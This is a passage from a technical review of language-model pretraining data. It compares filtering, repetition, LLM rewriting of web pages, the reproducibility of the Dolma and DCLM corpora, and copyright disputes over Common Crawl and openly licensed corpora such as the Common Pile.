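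The choice of measure matters at least as much. Mohri and colleagues' main results are losses on held-out text, which tend to favour the unfiltered pool. Wettig and colleagues found that filters raised benchmark accuracy but worsened perplexity. Mohri and colleagues also checked three benchmarks with fairly easy questions (PIQA, ARC-Easy and SocialIQA) and found roughly the same trends as for loss, but the scores were much noisier. Filtering may well keep its advantage for longer on a benchmark like MMLU than it does on loss. Fang and colleagues, who used CORE, still found the strict filter ahead after ten passes.

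Mohri and colleagues list other limits. They tested only pretraining, without a planned data order or later tuning. Newer crawls contain more AI-generated pages than DCLM-Pool. Rewritten or synthetic text might only postpone the crossing by supplying more good tokens. But if bad text helps mainly as a regularizer, synthetic text might be better than raw web text at any scale.

### What if the model is a mixture of experts?

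Another limit they mention is that all their models were dense, meaning that the models used every parameter for every token. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These models take less compute for their size, but they still have all their parameters to memorize with.

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent test, though it was not written as a reply. With 80 million active parameters, dense models tolerated about eight passes over the same text, while mixtures of experts started to deteriorate at four. The mixtures of experts did better than the dense models on fresh text but worse after 32 passes. The damage from repetition depended on the total number of parameters rather than the number active at once.

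Jha and colleagues also mixed DCLM-Pool and DCLM-Baseline in different proportions. At any given number of passes, more filtered text gave a lower loss. But filtering leaves less text, and a single pass over raw text beat 32 passes over filtered text. They think an intermediate filter with moderate repetition would probably beat both. Repetition hurts mixtures of experts more than dense models, so with mixtures of experts the raw pool might overtake filtered text at a lower level of compute than Mohri and colleagues estimate. But strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, kept mixtures of experts ahead of dense models even at 64 passes. That would let them repeat a small, clean dataset more times.

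### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

Developers short of text can also look for more in the pages that filters reject. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) does this by combining scores for qualities such as educational level, depth of reasoning and how quickly a page goes out of date. Others use a language model to rewrite rejected pages and improve them.

For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues at Nvidia first reduced the amount of good text they discarded. They scored every page with DCLM's classifier and two classifiers similar to FineWeb-Edu's, and used the highest of the three scores, so a page needed a high score from only one classifier. They also stopped applying heuristic rules to high-scoring pages after finding that such rules removed 18% of the high-quality tokens.

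Then they had Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, rewrite the best and worst pages in pieces short enough that it didn't drop details. It turned the worst pages into cleaner, Wikipedia-style text and the best into several new forms, including summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. The result was 4.4 trillion tokens of deduplicated web text and 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text.

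To test it, they trained 8-billion-parameter models on one trillion tokens each, changing only the 73% that came from the web:

| Web text | Total size | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part only | 1.1 trillion | 59.0 | 60.1 |

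The best-performing part combines the highest-scoring pages with the question-and-answer text. Nearly 90% of its lead over DCLM-Baseline comes from four multiple-choice tests: MMLU, CommonsenseQA, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. Some of the generated questions are also multiple-choice, so part of this gain may come from practice with the format.

Su and colleagues built the larger dataset for long training runs, but the experiment also can't show whether it is better for them. Each model read about 730 billion tokens of web text, which even DCLM-Baseline could supply with little repetition. Su and colleagues also trained one 8B model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3 on MMLU and Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3, but their averages over ten tests were almost equal, at 64.7 and 64.2. Meta used different data and settings, so a run of the same length on DCLM-Baseline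 would have been a better comparison.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, tested rewriting under conditions closer to a real shortage. They used DCLM's model sizes and training lengths but started from much smaller pools, so the top 10% chosen by DCLM's classifier would have to appear four times in training. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rewrite every page in the pool, first identifying the page's purpose and reasoning about how to serve it better. A new fastText classifier then selected the top 10% of the rewrites. About 82% of the rewritten text they added came from pages the ordinary filter would have discarded.

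| Scale | CORE, filtered web text | CORE, with rewritten text | CORE, filtered text from a pool twice as large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B-1x | 28.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 3B-1x | 36.2 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 7B-1x | 42.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 |

The last column is a control for repetition. Adding rewritten text halves the number of repeats, which might help whatever the new text contains. Doubling the supply of real text also halves the repeats, but it helped less. The one-point gain at 1B-1x is within the noise, and the gain at 3B-1x is only 0.2 points when rewritten text makes up half the mix rather than 40%. The gain at 7B-1x is more convincing, with MMLU rising from 32.6 to 44.7. Rewritten text on its own did worse than filtered web text at both scales tested.

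Rewriting takes a lot of compute. Running a model over text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the 70B model needs about 4.8 × 10²² operations just to process the 345 billion tokens of the 7B-1x pool as input. That is over eight times as many as training the 7B model takes. The compute is easier to justify if a developer reuses the rewritten text for many models, and Su and colleagues reduced it by using a much smaller rewriter.

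It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the recycled pages. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately let the 70B model draw on its own knowledge, while Su and colleagues asked theirs only to restyle or condense the original text. A model trained on Nguyen and colleagues' rewrites may partly be learning what Llama learned from Meta's private training data, and it may also pick up Llama's mistakes. *RePro* (2025) tries to limit this by training the rewriter with reinforcement learning to stay faithful to the original page.

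Rewritten text has nevertheless become a large part of some training mixtures. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over eight trillion tokens of synthetic text for the Trinity models. About 6.5 trillion of those tokens came from rephrasing web pages, which is more text than all of DCLM-Baseline. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mix.

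## Can the results be reproduced?

Most of the evidence about Dolma and DCLM comes from the groups that built them, so it matters whether others can check it. They could do this by obtaining the same text, rerunning an experiment to get about the same score, or seeing whether a conclusion holds with a different model, recipe or test. Both projects make the text easy to obtain, but rerunning the larger experiments takes more compute than most researchers have. Some conclusions have held up better than others.

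### What the projects released

| | Dolma | DCLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | The full corpus, about 11 TB | The 240-trillion-token pool, a smaller pool for each scale, and DCLM-Baseline |
| Licence on the text | ODC-By | CC-BY-4.0, plus Common Crawl's terms of use |
| Software | Curation toolkit (Apache 2.0) | Code for curating, training and testing (MIT) |
| Models | OLMo-1B | Models trained on DCLM-Baseline |
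| Records | Curves for the ablations | A log of 416 experiments and the human ratings of 499 documents |

DCLM's release is unusually complete. It includes a configuration file for each competition scale, and Li and colleagues say that others can use the published recipes to reproduce all of their results, including the plots. The experiment log may be the most useful part, because anyone can look up a score in it without training a model.

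Li and colleagues did not release any models or datasets that contain RedPajama's text, so anyone checking the experiments with Wikipedia, books and code would have to rebuild those mixtures. Retraining the fastText classifier raises a licensing problem because half of its positive examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, which contains output from OpenAI's models. Li and colleagues warn that developers can't use that dataset to train new models for commercial purposes.

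A group that rebuilt DCLM-Baseline from the pool would probably not get the same documents. The Bloom filter keeps the first copy of a passage it processes, so the result depends on the order of the files and on how the builder splits them into 100 shards. Researchers can avoid this by downloading the finished dataset.

Dolma's ablations are harder to repeat exactly. Soldaini and colleagues ran them on intermediate versions of the corpus, so a rerun with the released files would use slightly different text.

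### What it costs to check a result

| Experiment | H100 hours | Time on one eight-chip server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run at 400M-1x | 26 | 3 hours |
| One run at 1B-1x | 240 | 30 hours |
| One Dolma ablation run (estimate) | 1,100 | 6 days |
| One run at 7B-2x | 7,300 | 38 days |
| The whole DCLM project | 1.2 million | 17 years |

The Dolma figure assumes that Dolma's 1.2-billion-parameter models train as fast as DCLM's 1B-1x runs. At $3 an hour to rent an H100, a 1B-1x run costs about $700, a 7B-2x run about $22,000, and the whole DCLM project about $3.6 million.

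A student with a single H100 could train a model at the smallest scale in about a day. A university group with one eight-chip server could compare two datasets at 1B-1x, with three runs each, in just over a week. The same server would need about 11 weeks to compare two datasets at 7B-2x with one run each, so that check is realistic only for companies and for groups with a large cluster or a grant of supercomputer time. The DCLM team had time on two supercomputers in Jülich, Germany.

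Storage is less of an obstacle. The whole pool is 340 TB compressed, but the 1B-1x pool's proportional share is only about 2.3 TB, which fits on one hard drive.

Some of DCLM's results are much easier to check than others. DCLM-Baseline already leads FineWeb-Edu on CORE by 3.6 points at the 1B-1x scale (30.2 against 26.6), so two runs at that scale, which take 480 H100 hours in total, would be a reasonable first test. Its lead on MMLU appears only in models of about seven billion parameters, because smaller ones score close to chance.

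Li and colleagues tracked 859,000 of the 1.2 million hours and attributed the rest to failed runs and other compute they didn't record. 7B models used 83% of the tracked hours. Only 4,800 hours went to the 3B scale, enough for six or seven runs at 3B-1x. The comparison between scales is supposed to cover ten curation methods, so either some of the 3B runs weren't tracked or the correlation of 0.982 was calculated from fewer than ten datasets.

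### Which score should a rerun match?

The DCLM paper reports two sets of scores for DCLM-Baseline at 7B-1x, so anyone repeating the run also has to decide which to compare it with. The main comparison of models gives 44.1 on CORE and 38.3 on MMLU, while an appendix gives 44.8 and 42.2. The lower scores come from a run with a learning rate of 0.001, but the contest now specifies 0.002. The learning rate probably explains the difference, because in a separate test, a model trained on an earlier version of the dataset scored 44.1 at 0.001 and 44.8 at 0.002. A group that follows the current configuration should expect scores near the higher pair and shouldn't attribute the extra four points on MMLU to better data.

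Scores also differ at scales where the settings did not change. DCLM-Baseline has CORE scores of 30.2, 31.1 and 31.7 in three of the paper's 1B-1x experiments. This spread is about what one would expect from variation between runs.

Groups can get exactly the same results when they share the model and the test software. Li and colleagues reproduced the MMLU scores that Hugging Face had published for FineWeb-Edu by running Hugging Face's LightEval harness. A Google team retrained Olmo 3 7B from Ai2's published data and configurations and also matched the original.

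### Rebuilding RefinedWeb

A published recipe does not fully replace published data. The Falcon team described RefinedWeb's pipeline in detail but released only 600 billion of its five trillion tokens. Li and colleagues needed more text, so they rebuilt the dataset from Common Crawl, following the description but extracting the text with resiliparse.

| | Official release | DCLM's rebuild |
| --- | --- | --- |
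| Documents | 968 million | 2.0 billion |
| Shards for deduplication | 1 (inferred) | 16 |
| Documents that global MinHash would remove | 0% | 45% |
| CORE at 1B-1x | 25.1 | 27.5 |
| CORE at 7B-1x, original settings | 36.9 | 38.3 |
| CORE at 7B-1x, better settings | 39.7 | 39.7 |

The official release contains only about an eighth of RefinedWeb, which implies roughly eight billion documents in full. The two versions also come from different amounts of raw text, so their document counts are not evidence of a bad copy.

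The difference in duplicates is more informative. MinHash finds nothing to remove in the official RefinedWeb release, which suggests that the Falcon team deduplicated everything together. But elsewhere in the same paper, Li and colleagues write that the team deduplicated it in 100 shards. Evidently a careful reader of the original description could be unsure how the team did this step, which determines whether nearly half of the documents are kept.

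Models trained on the rebuild are nevertheless at least as good. The rebuild's 2.4-point lead at 1B-1x is close to the largest gap that chance could produce between two single runs, and the lead disappears at 7B-1x with the better settings. So the recipe roughly reproduced the dataset's performance, which is what most users care about, but not the dataset itself.

The choice of version still affects other results. DCLM compared all its quality filters with the rebuild, which scored 27.5, and fastText's gain over it was 2.7 points. Against the official release, the same model's gain would be 5.1 points, nearly twice as much. A paper that reports an improvement "over RefinedWeb" needs to specify which version it used.

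### Do the conclusions hold in other setups?

Li and colleagues retrained models on several groups' corpora at four sizes, and the resulting CORE scores show which parts of a ranking are stable:

| Corpus | 400M-1x | 1B-1x | 3B-1x | 7B-1x, original settings | 7B-1x, later run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 13.1 | 23.7 | 30.5 | 34.2 | 37.1 |
| Dolma | 13.6 | 25.8 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 38.2 |
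| RedPajama | 15.4 | 25.7 | 31.6 | 35.3 | 37.8 |
| RefinedWeb | 15.1 | 25.1 | 33.2 | 36.9 | 39.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 18.3 | 26.6 | – | – | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 18.0 | 30.2 | 37.1 | – | 44.8 |

C4 ranks last in every column, and DCLM-Baseline ranks clearly first from 1B-1x upward. The order of the others varies. RefinedWeb leads the four older corpora at 3B-1x and 7B-1x but trails Dolma and RedPajama at 1B-1x, and Dolma and RedPajama swap ranks at 7B-1x when the settings change. Whether web text alone beats the mixed corpora therefore depends on model size, at least for weakly filtered web text.

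Other laboratories have mostly confirmed the large effects. Hugging Face also found that Common Crawl's pre-extracted text is a poor starting point, and the WebOrganizer team found that DCLM's classifier helps.

DCLM-Baseline's lead over FineWeb-Edu is less certain. CuraWeb's developers at Meituan and the team behind the word-count filter found a much smaller lead on their own tests than the 5.4 points DCLM reported, and Hugging Face found almost none. DCLM-Baseline's advantage seems fairly reliable, but the original margin may not hold with another recipe.

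These groups are also less independent than their affiliations suggest. Luca Soldaini, one of Dolma's leaders, is also an author of the DCLM and WebOrganizer papers, and several other Ai2 researchers worked on DCLM. A confirmation from Meituan or Google is therefore stronger evidence than one from people who helped design the original experiment, though the overlap doesn't make the results wrong.

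### Corpora change after their release

Common Crawl accepts deletion requests and periodically removes pages from files it has already published. Li and colleagues gave DCLM-Pool one file for every raw Common Crawl file so that they can repeat these deletions in the pool. They also take removal requests by email.

DataComp-LM reports no plans to update DCLM-Pool, because participants need to work with the same data, and says that old versions won't be maintained. Deleting text without keeping old versions conflicts with that aim, since a group that downloaded the pool in 2024 and one that downloads it now may hold different text under the same name. A small random loss would hardly matter in a contest where participants discard 98% of the pool. But deletions fall mostly on sites whose owners object, including large news publishers, so they would affect a filter that favours well-edited writing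 more than the average loss would suggest.

Soldaini and colleagues offer tools for requesting removal from Dolma and write that they would give up some reproducibility where the data could cause people significant harm.

Version names cause confusion too. The Dolma paper describes version 1.6, which has 4.4 billion documents, and says that deduplication removed the empty ones. The "Dolma V1" that Li and colleagues tested had 5.2 billion documents, about 600 million of them empty, so it was probably a different version. DCLM's competition scales have also changed, since those in its README don't match those in its paper.

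Researchers can't fully solve the problem by crawling again, because the web has changed. Li and colleagues ended DCLM-Pool at the end of 2022 to limit the amount of text written by language models and to keep some data in reserve for future tests. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a sharp increase in websites blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023, after that cut-off. The same pipeline applied to newer snapshots would find more machine-written pages and fewer pages from sites that now block crawlers.

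Dolma's Reddit text is even harder to replace. Soldaini and colleagues took posts from December 2005 to March 2023 from Pushshift, a Reddit archive. Reddit ended that kind of bulk access later in 2023, so other researchers can use Ai2's copy but can't easily collect the posts again to check how Ai2 processed them.

### Copyright and the dispute over Common Crawl

An open licence on a corpus doesn't make the text in it free to copy. Kandpal and colleagues point out that ODC-By, the licence on Dolma and FineWeb, covers only the collection, not the individual documents, whose authors keep the copyright. Li and colleagues tell users of DCLM to respect third parties' rights.

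Soldaini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law on training with copyrighted text was largely unsettled. Some American legal scholars thought it might be fair use, an exception in US copyright law, while Israel and Japan already allowed it. They added that no existing tool could reliably find copyrighted works in a corpus of Dolma's size. They considered collecting text only from people who had consented or granted licences, but Dolma was meant to resemble the data behind existing models, and no leading model used such data.

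Reproducibility depends more on whether a corpus can be shared than on whether models can be trained on it. A company can keep the private copy it trains on, whereas an open project has to publish its text and can be made to take it down. The Pile has faced takedowns under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that lets copyright holders demand the removal of online copies. Anyone repeating an experiment on the original Pile may now struggle to get the same files.

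In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for major US publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease and desist letter, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. The group demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting protected content from the group's members and remove what it already holds. It also questioned whether Common Crawl obeys opt-out requests and deletes material when asked. Common Crawl publishes a list of site owners who have opted out, including the BBC, the Financial Times and Reuters, and a single entry from another trade body covers more than 900 news sites.

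The outcome could directly affect DCLM because Common Crawl hosts all of DCLM-Pool. DCLM-Baseline and the smaller contest pools are also on Hugging Face, but those copies contain text from the same websites and could be subject to the same demands.

Developers are being sued too. According to PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026), Reservoir alleges that Anthropic trained Claude on its lyrics through Common Crawl, Books3 and The Pile. No court has ruled on the claim. If such cases succeed, other developers will see more risk in publishing a list of their training sources.

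Some advocates of the open web worry as much about the reaction to scraping as about scraping itself. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026), Macpherson and Tumadóttir argue that blocking, exclusive deals and lawsuits have already measurably reduced the information available online, and that the most valuable content, usually written by people, is the most likely to disappear from public view. Some sites also block archives that have little to do with AI training. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that about 340 local news outlets in the US were limiting access by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages.

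### The Common Pile

One way around the copyright problem is to use only text that anyone may share. Kandpal and colleagues did this to build the Common Pile, about 8 TB of text from 30 sources. They accepted public-domain works and works whose licences let anyone use, change and redistribute them for any purpose, so they excluded works under Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. The sources include research papers, computer code, US government documents, court decisions, old books, wikis and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

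It is hard to tell whether a licence is genuine, because people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant. The team left out several popular datasets for this reason. For web pages, it searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. Because a notice may cover only one photograph on a page, the team checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything.

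The project also tested how reusable the earlier releases are. Kandpal and colleagues cleaned and deduplicated the text with Dolma's toolkit and filtered the web pages with a version of DCLM's classifier, using a very low threshold that removed only obvious noise. They then trained a small model on each large source and gave more weight to the sources that produced better models.

To compare datasets, Kandpal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens each, using FineWeb's recipe. The Common Pile model beat models trained on three other openly licensed corpora on all seven benchmarks. The FineWeb model scored highest on most benchmarks, but the Common Pile model scored highest on MMLU and ARC. The Common Pile model did clearly worse on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA, on which FineWeb-Edu had also trailed DCLM-Baseline. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that openly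 licensed text contains too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies.

The comparison may slightly favour the Common Pile. Its team doubled the weight decay in FineWeb's recipe because this gave slightly better results, possibly due to the large amount of repeated text in the Common Pile.

The team also trained two seven-billion-parameter models. Comma v0.1-1T, trained on one trillion tokens, outperformed models of the same size and training length, including the first Llama 7B, on more than half of the benchmarks. It was far ahead on code and again behind on HellaSwag and PIQA. Comma v0.1-2T, trained on two trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2 7B and an OLMo model trained for equally long, and did especially well on MMLU and code. These results show that openly licensed text can produce a model comparable to those of 2023. They are weaker evidence about the quality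 of the text itself, because the older models also differ from Comma in architecture and training recipe.

The supply of openly licensed text may be a bigger limit than its quality. The one-trillion-token run was designed to repeat some sources six times. The longer run used the same mixture and repeated some sources up to 16 times, and Kandpal and colleagues expect that a mixture designed for two trillion tokens would have done better. They also compared the Comma models with Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens and beat both on most benchmarks.
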